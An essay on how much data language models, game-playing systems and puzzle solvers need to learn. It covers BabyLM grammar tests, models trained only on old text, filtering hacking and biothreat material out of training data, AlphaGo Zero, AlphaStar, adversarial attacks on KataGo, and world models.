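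Bazin and colleagues conclude that these experiments neither refute Chomsky nor show that inborn grammar is necessary. They are right about the disputed constructions, but the evidence against Chomsky is stronger for ordinary grammar, since GPT-BERT came within three points of individual human judges on BLiMP without any built-in grammar. Most of English grammar seems learnable from the number of words a child encounters, if we overlook the repeated readings and the borrowed text.

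### What a few well-chosen sentences can do

More text does surprisingly little to close the remaining gaps. In *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*, Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026) trained a GPT-2 with 124 million parameters on 100 million tokens of web text, and it scored 74.8% on BLiMP. Training on a hundred times as much text raised the score to 80.1%, and Llama-3 70B, trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, reached 84.2%. On some constructions, the extra text barely improved accuracy.

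One of these involves sentences such as "It's herself that Anna blamed", where "herself" comes before the person it refers to. The incorrect version is "It's herself that blamed Anna". The small model chose correctly 37.2% of the time, worse than guessing, so it had learned something that misled it. After training on a hundred times as much text, it scored 36.2%. Llama-3 70B scored 49.6%.

Renduchintala and Bhatia then replaced 1% of the small model's text with passages written to contain the construction. Another language model wrote these passages as stories, articles and other ordinary genres, following a grammatical template. The million new tokens included only about 3,000 sentences with the construction. The small model's score rose to 78.9%, far above that of a model with over 500 times as many parameters and 150,000 times as much training text. With just 30 example sentences, it reached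 72.3%. It scored 44.7% when the added machine-written text was unrelated to the construction, so most of the improvement came from the examples themselves.

They repeated this for the nine constructions on which the small model did worst. Eight improved, one of them from 20.9% to 69.4%, and overall grammar scores stayed about the same or rose slightly. But two of the eight were still below chance and two were barely above it. The ninth, another test of words like "herself", didn't improve. The researchers suspect that a misleading noun close to the word prevented it from improving.

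The experiment shows that these failures came mostly from a lack of suitable examples, and that a small network can learn a rule from very few. It doesn't show that 100 million tokens can generally replace 15 trillion, because someone had to know which constructions the network would fail on, and a 120-billion-parameter model, itself trained on a vast amount of text, wrote the examples. Children don't have this kind of help, but a developer could use one large model to write small training sets for other models.

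This result differs from the one for Yang and colleagues' questions. Thirty sentences were enough to teach one rule, but examples at their natural rate had no effect on the other. How much data a rule requires seems to depend heavily on what the network has already learned and which wrong rule the correct one has to replace.

### Getting more from the same text

The simplest way to get more from a small collection of text is to train on it more than once. Each training step changes the model only slightly, so one pass leaves much unlearned. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff and colleagues found that training for up to about four passes lowers the loss nearly as much as training on the same quantity of new text. Further passes help less and less, and eventually stop helping.

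Training repeatedly on the same text eventually stops helping because the network starts to memorise incidental details of wording. Kim and colleagues estimate that two remedies, heavily penalising large parameter values and averaging the predictions of several models, could help as much as having about five times as much text. Averaging helps because the models memorise different details, some of which cancel out. Running several models takes more computation, but developers can train a single model to imitate the group. BabyLlama, an entry in the first BabyLM round, already did this on a small scale.

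Another method is to generate new text from existing text. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025), by Zitong Yang and colleagues, first finds pairs of related documents in a collection, such as two articles about the same subject. A model learns to write the second document of each pair when given the first. It then produces new documents from the whole collection, and a fresh model trains on both the original and the new text. With the same amount of computation, this worked better than repeating the original text, and it gave up to 60% of the improvement that 20 times as much original text would have given.

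The new documents can make connections between documents explicit, which a network might otherwise need many more examples to learn. They can't add facts about the world that the collection lacked, because no outside model supplies knowledge here. BabyLM entrants more often use a larger model to generate simple stories or paraphrases, which brings in outside knowledge.

A network can also be trained on data that contain no language. Yang and colleagues trained some of their GPT-2 models for 2,000 steps on sequences of brackets, in which every opening bracket has a matching closing bracket later. Keeping track of open brackets resembles keeping track of unfinished clauses. This training, combined with a bias towards recent words that faded as training went on, helped with islands but not reliably with the other constructions.

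In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee and colleagues (2026) first trained language models on sequences generated by cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change step by step. A small random neural network serves as the rule for these changes. Each sequence follows a different rule, so a model has to infer the rule from earlier states to predict the next one. After training on 164 million tokens of this data, models learned ordinary text up to 1.6 times faster and ended with up to 6% better predictions. This helped more than first training on 1.6 billion tokens of web text.

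Because the data contain no information about the world, this result suggests that part of what a model gets from text is general practice in finding patterns. Computers can generate unlimited data for such practice. However, the gain is small, and the models still needed ordinary text afterwards.

None of these savings comes close to closing the gap between models and people. The gains from repetition and from Kim and colleagues' methods overlap, because their standard method already reread its text. Even if the two gains multiplied fully, they would reduce the text needed by a factor of about 20, but the gap is a factor of 10,000 or more.

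### Knowledge and reasoning

The same models that nearly match people on grammar do poorly on EWoK, a test of basic world knowledge. Most 2024 BabyLM entries scored close to 50%, which is chance, and the best, GPT-BERT, scored 58.4%. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the training text may not contain the knowledge EWoK tests, or that these networks may learn the patterns of language more readily than the relations between things. The first explanation would not be surprising, since people rarely say that a dropped cup falls, and children learn it without being told.

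GPT-BERT averaged 81.5% on GLUE, but models receive further training on each GLUE task, with up to 10,000 examples since 2025. The organisers use this training because their baselines often performed at chance when given only a prompt, with or without examples. Charpentier and colleagues still found no robust in-context learning at this scale in 2025, and Gul and colleagues listed it as an open problem in 2026. The 2025 organisers attributed the failure to a lack of induction heads, which they expected to need billions of tokens to form. Fittschen and colleagues later saw these heads form within 30 million words in their own small models, so a lack of them may not be the whole explanation.

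A 2025 workshop paper tested whether language models notice when a speaker breaks the ordinary rules of cooperative conversation, for example by giving an irrelevant answer. Models trained on more text did better, but those trained on 100 million words did much worse than children.

The competition was not designed to test whether broad knowledge and reasoning can come from so little text. In 2024 the organisers removed test questions containing words that were rare or absent in the training collections, and in 2025 they left out tasks that a model couldn't reasonably learn from them. Good scores on the remaining questions and tasks therefore can't show that so little text is enough for general ability. Nor can poor scores rule it out, because the organisers' GPT-BERT models had at most about 120 million parameters and learned only from words, whereas a child who has heard the same number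 of words has also spent years handling the things they describe.

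## Experiments that withhold a subject from training

The BabyLM Challenge limits how much text a model reads. Other experiments leave a whole subject out of the training text and test whether the model can work it out. For example, a model that has read nothing written after 1900 can't have memorised the theory of relativity. If it produces the theory, it must have worked it out from older physics or from hints in the question.

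Memory and reasoning are hard to separate in an ordinary model. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) illustrates this with a 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model. Each question gave the model two scientific proposals and asked which one reinterpreted an existing theory, so guessing would score 50%. Einstein, for example, reinterpreted a theory when he kept Hendrik Lorentz's equations but dropped the aether, the medium that Lorentz thought carried light. The model answered three versions of the questions: one with the real names, one with every name replaced, and one that also removed the figures on how well each proposal fitted the data.

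| Case | Real names | Names replaced | Names replaced, no figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Einstein or Lorentz | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or twinned crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Two invented cases | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All 60 trials | 87% | 48% | 53% |

Without the names, the model did no better overall than a coin toss, and the researchers conclude that it behaves as if it were recalling the answers. But scores fell just as sharply on the invented cases, so memory may not be the whole explanation. Familiar names may also help the model understand the question. The model also chose Einstein every time, even when he wasn't named, and the experiment can't show whether it judged well or recognised the story. Leaving the subject out of the training text avoids this ambiguity.

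### A language model from 1930

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe the largest model they know of that was trained only on old text. Talkie has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose that cutoff because US copyright on older works has expired.

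Talkie was trained on about 2,000 times as much language as a 13-year-old has heard, and its 20 tokens per parameter match the Chinchilla ratio. But Llama 3.1 took nearly 1,900 times as much computation to train. Talkie is therefore a weak model by current standards, and many of its failures may be unrelated to the age of its training text.

To allow for this, the team trained a "modern twin" on web pages, with the same design and amount of computation. The two models performed similarly on tests of language understanding and numeracy. Talkie did worse on tests of knowledge, but many of the questions would have made no sense in 1930, and removing them roughly halved the gap. Levine and colleagues suspect that the rest comes from badly transcribed text and a different mix of subjects.

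Basic skill with language and numbers therefore doesn't seem to depend on anything specific to the web or on knowledge of the past 95 years. However, both models still needed hundreds of billions of tokens to acquire it.

The team also measured how well talkie predicted short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events from the *New York Times*. Its prediction error was higher for events after 1930. The increase was largest for events in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

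### Learning to program without having read about computers

The programming language Python dates from 1991, so talkie's training text should contain none of it. Levine and colleagues tested in-context learning by giving models of several sizes a few example programs in the prompt and then asking for new ones. Each model had 100 attempts at each exercise and passed if any attempt worked.

The models trained on old text did far worse than their modern twins, which were trained on web pages that included code. Every correct program the old-text models wrote was either a single simple line, such as adding two numbers, or a small change to an example. One prompt contained a function that encoded a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the task was to write a function to decode it. Talkie copied the encoding function and changed a plus sign to a minus sign.

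The team thinks this success suggests that talkie understands inverse functions, and it might. People wrote about ciphers long before 1930, so the model could have connected the exercise with something in its training data. But a model that copied the example and made small random changes might also find the answer in 100 attempts.

Scores rose slowly but steadily as the team used more computation. This trend is better evidence than any single program, because the larger models seem to have learned more from the same few examples. The scores are still too low to show whether the trend would lead to useful programming. Computation and design were the same within each pair, so the scores show how much the twins gained from having read code.

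### Leaks and scanning errors

Keeping later facts out of old text is difficult because some documents carry the wrong date and some old books have modern introductions or footnotes. Levine and colleagues filtered out documents with modern phrases but missed some. An earlier 7-billion-parameter version of talkie could describe Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal laws. The larger version has learned some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), which summarises a *Nature* article about such models, reports that talkie sometimes answered questions about the 1950s correctly.

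How much a leak matters depends on the test. Facts about the division of Germany don't help a model write Python, but in a test of whether a model can discover relativity, a single modern footnote could reveal the answer.

Scanning errors, by contrast, make the model look worse. Nobody published digitally in 1930, so software had to transcribe every page, and it can turn a badly printed page into stray symbols. In a controlled comparison, models trained on these raw transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic corrections raised this to about 70%. Newer transcription software makes fewer mistakes, but it sometimes inserts modern facts.

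Training also exposed the chatbot version of talkie to some modern influence. Its first training exercises came from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but the team then used two modern models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 to grade its answers and Claude Opus 4.6 to hold practice conversations with it. After similar training, the 7-billion-parameter version answered in the style of a web listicle.

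The team planned to release a model as capable as GPT-3 in the summer of 2026. It estimated it could collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough for a model similar to the original ChatGPT. In mid-September, the talkie website still described the GPT-3-level model as a plan.

Training a model only on texts from one period can be a handicap even in predicting that period's prose. *TimeCapsule* (Grigorian and Yaghoobian, 2026) trained a smaller model, with 1.2 billion parameters, only on Victorian texts from 1800 to 1875. When prompted to explain what a computer was, the model described it as a "hypertrophied lung". Its perplexity on Victorian prose it hadn't seen was 45.4% lower than that of a GPT-2 model, but larger modern models predicted the same prose better still because they were trained on a wider range of text.

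### The Einstein test

In February 2026, at a summit in New Delhi, Google DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis proposed a test for general AI. Developers would train a model on human knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it could discover general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The model could build on special relativity and the idea that a person in a closed box can't tell gravity from acceleration, both of which Einstein had published by 1911.

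Michael Hla, an independent researcher, set his model the harder task of arriving at quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity. The model, Machina Mirabilis, has 3.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. Hla described observations to the model, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. He also gave it Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift, which led to general relativity.

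The model came close at least once. It suggested that in the photoelectric effect, light breaks up into many separate pulses, which resembles the modern idea that light comes in small packets of energy, but it didn't develop the suggestion. According to 张, the model failed most of the time. It could produce plausible language about physics, but it mostly imitated old texts without grasping how the phenomena were related.

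The near miss is weak evidence of discovery. Newton thought light was made of particles, and the idea appears often in texts from before 1900. Someone who knows the right answer will also notice one promising sentence among many wrong ones. Hla also helped the model by pointing out in the prompts which observations mattered, which physicists at the time had to work out themselves.

The failures are weak evidence of what larger models could do, because training Machina Mirabilis took only about a fiftieth of the computation used for talkie. But they fit the wider pattern of inefficient learning. The model was trained on about 40 times as many words as Frank estimates for a bookish 20-year-old, and Einstein is unlikely to have read anywhere near the model's total.

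In *The Einstein Test*, Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026) propose a more formal version. A committee of experts would choose a historical breakthrough and assemble everything known before it, leaving out later knowledge. The system could train on this collection and consult it during the test. The researchers acknowledge that preparing the data would be hard, as talkie's leaks also suggest.

### Whether language models can invent explanations

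Some researchers expect language models to fail such a test however large they are. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, distinguishes *induction* (finding patterns in data), *deduction* (deriving consequences from premises) and *abduction* (inventing new explanations). He thinks that language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but have no mechanism for abduction. He argues that more data wouldn't have solved Einstein's problem, because there were few relevant observations to learn from.

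Zahavy's claim is narrower than his title. According to the technology news site The Decoder, he thinks a language model can't invent a cause that nobody has yet put into words. He accepts that a model can choose the most plausible of several known explanations, as a doctor does when making a diagnosis, and he thinks it could probably derive general relativity if someone gave it Einstein's premises.

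Models trained on old text can't settle this question, because they are also bad at deduction. AI systems found mathematical proofs later in 2026, at least one of which used a completely new construction, and these proofs suggest that Zahavy underestimated what models can invent. But a proposed physical cause, unlike a mathematical construction, can't be checked by logic alone, because it also has to match the world.

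A group that included Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, tested more directly whether a network can find a physical law without being given it. 张 reports that the researchers trained a model on many simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's laws. The model learned something about the orbits, but it didn't find the law of gravity. Instead, it learned a different incorrect law for each planetary system.

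A shortage of data can't easily explain this result, since researchers can simulate as many planetary systems as they want. The network seems to have lacked a strong enough preference for simple explanations. A single law covering all systems is a much shorter program than a separate law for each, so Solomonoff's ideal learner would favour it from the start. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, the lead author, Keyon Vafa, says that people routinely go from making good predictions to understanding the world.

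### Removing hazardous material

Developers also withhold subjects to make their models safer. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose parameters anyone can download. To limit misuse, it first removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results on the company's own hacking test:

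| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But it undid only about a sixth of the improvement over K3, so most of that improvement must have come from elsewhere.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot hadn't set out to teach the model to hack, but its hacking scores rose steadily as the company did more post-training. Moonshot traced the rise to security-related text in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both but kept the ordinary programming tasks.

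K3 had been weak at hacking despite doing well on general tests. The Decoder suggested that this might be because Moonshot trained K3 largely on answers from Anthropic's Claude, as a US official has alleged. Anthropic blocks advanced requests for help with cyberattacks, so those answers would contain little about the subject. This may explain part of the weakness, but K3.1 Pro reached 81% after Moonshot had removed security material from its training data, so a model can apparently make up most of the difference through better general skills.

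*Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports a different outcome for biology. It filtered documents related to biological threats out of the pretraining text and trained models from scratch on the rest. These models lacked much of the hazardous knowledge but did about as well on unrelated subjects as models trained on the unfiltered text. They could still use the missing facts and reason about them when the prompt included them.

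### Why removal costs more in some cases than in others

The results most likely differ because a model can assemble some skills from what remains in the training data. Finding a security flaw takes many of the same skills as fixing an ordinary bug, including reading unfamiliar code and testing guesses about what it does. Kimi's training still included practice at all of these. But many biological facts are arbitrary in the sense used earlier, so a model that hasn't read them usually can't derive them.

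Marosi and Antal's chess models support this explanation, since they needed much less training to learn the withheld responses to check than to learn a scrambled version of the same task. Talkie's difficulty with Python also fits. Its training text covered arithmetic, logic and ciphers, but a programming language also has many arbitrary conventions, and a few examples can't show them all.

The removals also differed in how complete they were. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as a post-trained version of K3. The company removed security material only from the later stages of training, so K3.1 Pro may have kept whatever K3 had learned about security in its original pretraining. The biology filter applied from the start. The two results may therefore differ partly because of when the developers removed the material, rather than because of the subject.

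Model size probably matters too. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far more than the models in the biology study or any of those trained on old text. A larger model can learn more from the few relevant passages that a filter misses, and the slow rise in Python scores suggests that it also learns more from a handful of examples. To separate these effects, researchers would have to remove the same subject from the training data of models of several sizes and test them all the same way.

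Withholding relativity from training would be hard at the scale of today's leading models. Old text contains almost nothing about relativity, but there is too little of it. Even a trillion tokens of it would be less than a fifteenth of Llama 3.1's training data. Modern text is much more plentiful, but it mentions relativity in so many places, from satellite navigation manuals to science fiction, that a filter would almost certainly miss some mentions.

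## Systems that learn without human examples

A system that produces its own training data doesn't need human writing filtered out of that data. If it never sees a human example, its abilities must come from its own experience or from what its designers built in. The clearest examples are systems that learn to play board games.

### How AlphaGo Zero learned Go

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, four games to one. AlphaGo had first learned to predict the moves of human experts. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, which instead started from random parameters and the rules of the game.

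AlphaGo Zero has a single neural network. For any position, the network gives a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. Training repeats four steps:

1. Before each move, the program searches ahead 1,600 times, using the network to choose which moves to explore and to judge the positions they lead to. This takes about 0.4 seconds.
2. It plays one of the moves that the search explored most, then does the same for the other side until the game ends. Each round consists of 25,000 games.
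3. It retrains the network on positions from the latest 500,000 games, to predict both the search's preferred moves and the eventual winner.
4. The new network plays 400 games against the best one so far, and replaces it if it wins more than 55% of them.

At each point in the search, the program tries the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √T / (1 + N)

Q is the average judgement of the positions that the move has led to so far, on a scale from −1 (lost) to +1 (won). P is the probability the network gave the move, N is the number of times the search has tried it, T is the total number of tries for all moves, and c is a constant. Suppose c is 1 and T is 100. A move with Q = 0.5, P = 0.6 and 79 tries scores 0.575. A less promising move with Q = 0.4, P = 0.1 and 3 tries scores 0.65, so the program tries that move next. As the tries add up, the second term shrinks and the search settles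 on the moves that have worked best.

The retraining step minimises

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π ln p

plus a small penalty on large parameters. Here z is the actual result (+1 or −1), v is the network's prediction of it, π is the share of the search's tries that went to each move, and p is the network's probability for that move. The second part closely resembles a language model's loss, except that the network learns to predict its own search's preferred moves instead of a person's words.

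The loop works because the program plays much better with search than without it. After the longest training run, the network alone had a rating of 3,055 on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. With search, the same network reached 5,185. So in each round, the network imitates a player much stronger than itself, which makes the next search stronger. Each game also gives the network far more information than the result alone, because the search provides a set of preferred moves for every position.

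| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | 3 days | 40 days |
| Games against itself | 4.9 million | 29 million |
| Opponent in the final match | AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol | AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 |
| Result | 100–0 | 89–11 |

AlphaGo Master is the more informative opponent because it used the same network design and learning method as AlphaGo Zero, but started from human games and used features designed by people. Silver and colleagues also trained a copy of AlphaGo Zero's network purely on human games. This copy was stronger at first and stayed better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours.

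AlphaGo Zero learned much of human Go theory on its own, but in a different order than people do. After three hours of training it focused on capturing stones, as beginners do, and by 19 hours its play reflected the basics of territory and of which groups of stones can survive. It discovered standard corner sequences and later played new ones more often. It was late to learn *ladders*, long zigzag chases that human players learn early.

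### No human data, but a great deal of experience

AlphaGo Zero learned quickly but needed a lot of experience. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, describe the program as accumulating thousands of years of human knowledge in a few days, and some people took this speed as a sign that general machine intelligence could arrive suddenly. The program played 4.9 million games against itself in one training run and 29 million in a longer one. A person playing ten games a day would need over 1,300 years to match the first run and nearly 8,000 to match the second.

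These figures leave out the search AlphaGo Zero did before each move. If games averaged 200 moves, the first run involved about a billion moves and about 1.6 trillion search steps. It took only three days because many computers played at once. Chollet's measure gives learners lower scores for using more experience, so by that measure AlphaGo Zero was much less intelligent than Lee Sedol, even though its predecessor had already beaten him.

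The program also had some built-in knowledge. Silver and colleagues list the rules, the scoring method, the grid shape of the board, and the fact that rotating or reflecting a position doesn't change its value. The rules matter most because they act as a perfect simulator. The program could compute exactly where any sequence of moves would lead, instantly and at no risk, and could always determine who had won.

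DeepMind soon showed that the method wasn't specific to Go. Its next version, *AlphaZero*, separately learned chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go. *Learning to Play* (2026) credits it as the first program that was both general and strong at these games. AlphaZero slightly outperformed AlphaGo Zero even though it no longer used the symmetries of the Go board. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), it examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, against 70 million for the conventional program Stockfish, but it had learned from training which positions were worth examining.

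Better methods have since considerably reduced the amount of self-play needed. The Go program KataGo learns in much the same way, but its network also has to predict things like the opponent's next move and which player will own each point on the board. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, say that this and other changes made KataGo several orders of magnitude more efficient than an earlier replication of AlphaZero, in both data and computation. Much of the original self-play was therefore unnecessary, even for superhuman Go.

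### Why AlphaStar needed human games

StarCraft II is a much more complicated game than Go. Two players gather resources, build bases and command armies in real time, and each sees only the parts of the map near their own units. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues report in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that DeepMind's program AlphaStar has about 10^26 possible choices at every step, and that a game takes thousands of steps.

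AlphaStar started with human examples rather than the rules alone, first learning to imitate 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. Imitation, with some extra training on winning games by the very best players, was enough to beat 84% of ranked human players. After another 44 days of reinforcement learning, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of them.

Vinyals and colleagues found human data critical for training AlphaStar. Their example is a program that has learned to fight with ground units. To switch to aircraft, it must make a long sequence of correct decisions, first to construct them and then to use them well. Random experiments are very unlikely to hit on the whole sequence, and a program that uses aircraft clumsily will lose more often, so reinforcement learning will steer it back to ground units. Human games show that such strategies exist, so AlphaStar kept using the games after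 the imitation stage. Training penalised it for straying too far from human behaviour and sometimes rewarded it for following the opening strategy of a randomly chosen human game.

Having the program play copies of itself wasn't enough either. In StarCraft, as in rock-paper-scissors, strategy A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A, so a program that only learns to beat its latest version may cycle through the same strategies without improving overall. The team set up a league of 12 learning agents, including three main players, one for each of the game's factions. The other nine specialised in finding weaknesses in the main players or in the league as a whole. The league also kept frozen copies of earlier versions, almost 900 in all, to keep the main players from forgetting how to beat old strategies.

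The paper doesn't say how much StarCraft this added up to, but the LessWrong post discussed earlier estimates it from the computing setup. Each of the 12 agents generated about 25,000 new steps a second, and a step lasted about 0.369 seconds of game time:

12 × 25,000 × 0.369 × 44 days ≈ 4.2 × 10^11 seconds ≈ 13,300 years

That is roughly 1,100 years per agent. At ten minutes a game, the human recordings total about 18.5 years, so the league's own play was about 720 times as long. Yet a person can become competitive at StarCraft in less than a year.

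Human data made up a tiny share of AlphaStar's experience, but the program relied on it to explore. The comparison without human data used much less training than the full run, so it doesn't rule out that self-play alone could have worked. It does suggest that a perfect simulator isn't always enough, because a learner also has to come across good strategies often enough to learn from them.

### What self-play can miss

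A system trained on millions of games can still have weaknesses that an opponent can exploit. Wang and colleagues trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo, which plays far better than any human. The opponent played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo and could consult KataGo's network to see how it would respond. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman strength, and its training used less than 14% as much computation as KataGo's.

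The opponent plays Go badly enough that amateurs beat it. It wins by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a small group, then surrounding the ring. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late to save the stones. Searching more positions helps only partly, since the opponent still won 72% of games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move. Human experts have learned the strategy and, without computer help, used it to beat several superhuman programs.

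Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried to fix the weakness in three ways:

| Defence | Result against a newly trained opponent |
|---|---|
| KataGo practises from examples of the ring position | A slight variant of the trick won up to 92% of games |
| KataGo and an attacker take turns learning, for nine rounds | One new attacker won 81%, using under 5% of the computation spent on the defence |
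| A vision transformer replaces KataGo's type of network | Ring attacks still beat it |

The first defence stopped the original attack completely. But the network had learned to avoid particular shapes rather than the general danger, so an opponent could get around the defence by changing the size of the ring or the stones inside it. A person can explain the danger to a novice in a few words, and the novice will recognise every version.

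Since changing the network didn't help, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself causes the weakness. A program that only plays an equally strong opponent with the same habits and blind spots is unlikely to explore positions that neither would choose. Wang and colleagues had expected self-play to remove any easily exploited weakness, but it didn't. AlphaStar's league is partly a remedy for this, but AlphaStar's public matches didn't test whether an opponent who studied it could beat it reliably.

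As with the text experiments, variety matters as well as volume. Twice as many games of the usual kind might teach KataGo almost nothing about rings, and a system that generates all its own experience has no outside examples to reveal what that experience lacks.

### Learning inside a world model

A program can play millions of games of Go in three days, but a robot can't drop millions of cups in that time. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026) argues that the main obstacle for reinforcement learning is now the time and resources that interaction requires, not the learning algorithm. Training an AI model can take days, and checking a scientific result can take months, so learning to do either through thousands of attempts is impractical.

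One solution is to learn the simulator. The system collects a little real experience and uses it to train a network, called a *world model*, to predict what each action will lead to. The system can then practise inside the model as much as its computing power allows. If the model's predictions turn out to be wrong, the system can collect more real data and correct them.

*EfficientZero V2* (2024) applies this to old Atari video games and simulated robots. Its world model predicts only an internal summary of the game, not future screens, and the program searches through these predictions much as AlphaGo Zero searches through Go positions. To save computation, the search samples a few possible actions and repeatedly drops the less promising ones. The program also re-examines old experience with its latest network to learn more from it.

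In the standard test, the program gets 100,000 actions in each game. Each action lasts four frames at 60 frames a second, so this is a little under two hours of play. Researchers then rescale the program's score so that 0 is random play and 1 is a human player's score. EfficientZero V2 averaged 2.43 over 26 games, with a median of 1.29, and beat the human on 15 of them.

| Game | EfficientZero V2 | Human |
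|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 62,000 | 8,500 |
| Crazy Climber | 112,000 | 36,000 |
| Demon Attack | 23,000 | 2,000 |
| Alien | 1,500 | 7,100 |
| Seaquest | 2,000 | 42,000 |
| Private Eye | 100 | about 70,000 |

A few huge wins pull up the mean, so the median and the number of games won are better guides. In nine of the 26 games, the human beat every deep reinforcement learning method in the comparison. The program does well at fast games that reward good reactions every few seconds, but badly at games where a player has to explore a maze or complete a long sequence of actions before scoring. A world model can't help much with a reward the program has never reached, and random exploration rarely reaches such rewards. People do better partly because they already know what keys and ladders are for, and they take much longer when a game disguises such objects.

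The Dreamer programs use their world models for practice. DreamerV3 learned without any human demonstrations to find diamonds in the building game Minecraft, which takes thousands of correct decisions. It alternated between playing the real game and practising in its world model. Dreamer 4, from 2025, built a video simulator of Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recordings of people playing, then practised entirely inside the simulator, without playing the real game during training. Its rewards were based on events marked in the recordings. It also found diamonds, and did substantially better than earlier systems that had used 100 times as much data.

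Dreamer 4's simulator learned most of what it needed to predict the effects of actions even when it had the players' key presses for only 100 of the 2,500 hours. This suggests that systems might be able to learn from ordinary video, which has no record of the actions taken. But 2,500 hours is more than 100 days of continuous play, by people who already knew how to play. Dreamer 4 learned from these human examples without live experience, while DreamerV3 learned from live experience without human examples.

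Byrnes objects to counting only the real experience in such comparisons. Even if AlphaZero needed just 100 games with an outside simulator to learn the rules and could have simulated the other 40 million internally, he would still regard the 40 million as an important fact about how it learns. A child imagining a chess game isn't paying much attention to the world, so imagined practice replaces other experience instead of adding to it.

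He is right if the aim is to explain why children learn so quickly, because two hours of Atari plus an enormous amount of simulated practice isn't much like two hours of human play. But for an engineer who is short of real data, using more computation instead makes sense, because computers can simulate practice much faster than a person can imagine it, and developers can buy more computers.

Even companies that use world models heavily still need real data. According to the LessWrong post, Waymo trains its driving software on billions of simulated miles from a learned world model, and Tesla does something similar. But Waymo's cars had also driven about 200 million real miles autonomously, and Tesla's customers had driven 10 billion while supervising its software. The post suggests that real data is still needed because the networks are too small, since Tesla's current hardware has room for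 only about 32 billion parameters. That may be part of the explanation, but most existing world models also predict one short step at a time. People can plan in larger units, such as "drive to the airport", without imagining every turn of the wheel.

### Puzzle solvers that start from nothing

Games reward one skill at a time, whereas Chollet designed the ARC puzzles to test whether a system can work out a new rule from a few examples, which is closer to his definition of intelligence. Each puzzle shows two or more pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver must apply that rule to a new grid. The rule might be to fill every closed shape with yellow, or to extend each line until it hits a wall.

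Three systems from 2025 attempted the puzzles with small networks trained from scratch, without pretraining on text. CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, trains only on the puzzle it is trying to solve. It starts with a random network and searches for the shortest description of the grids it is given, including the new one. Its answer is the missing grid that this description implies. The method is a practical relative of Solomonoff's ideal learner, which also favors the shortest explanation. It takes about 20 minutes per puzzle on a gaming graphics card.

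The Tiny Recursive Model, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, produces a rough answer and then revises it repeatedly with the same two-layer network. *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* treats the puzzle grids as pictures and uses a type of network designed for image recognition. Both systems train on about a thousand puzzles or fewer, but create more by rotating, recolouring or otherwise varying them. They also learn from the worked examples in the test puzzles, though not from the answers.

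| System | Parameters | Training data | Score on ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 76,000 | The puzzle itself | 20% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | About 1,000 puzzles, with many variants | 45% |
| *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* | 18 million | 400 puzzles plus generated examples | 54.5%, or 60.4% for several networks combined |

An average person scores about 60% on the same puzzles. The largest Llama 3.1 model has nearly 58,000 times as many parameters as the Tiny Recursive Model. Finding abstract rules from a few examples evidently doesn't require training on text.

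However, these systems rely on strong priors. CompressARC's designers built in the assumption that rotating a puzzle or swapping its colours shouldn't change how to solve it. The vision system did better when its design reflected the two-dimensional layout of the grids, and its extra training examples came from programs that a person had written for each training puzzle. One reader of the LessWrong post cites the vision system as evidence that even supposedly abstract tests depend on human priors, in this case visual ones. This is a fair point, and learning theory would also lead us to expect that dependence.

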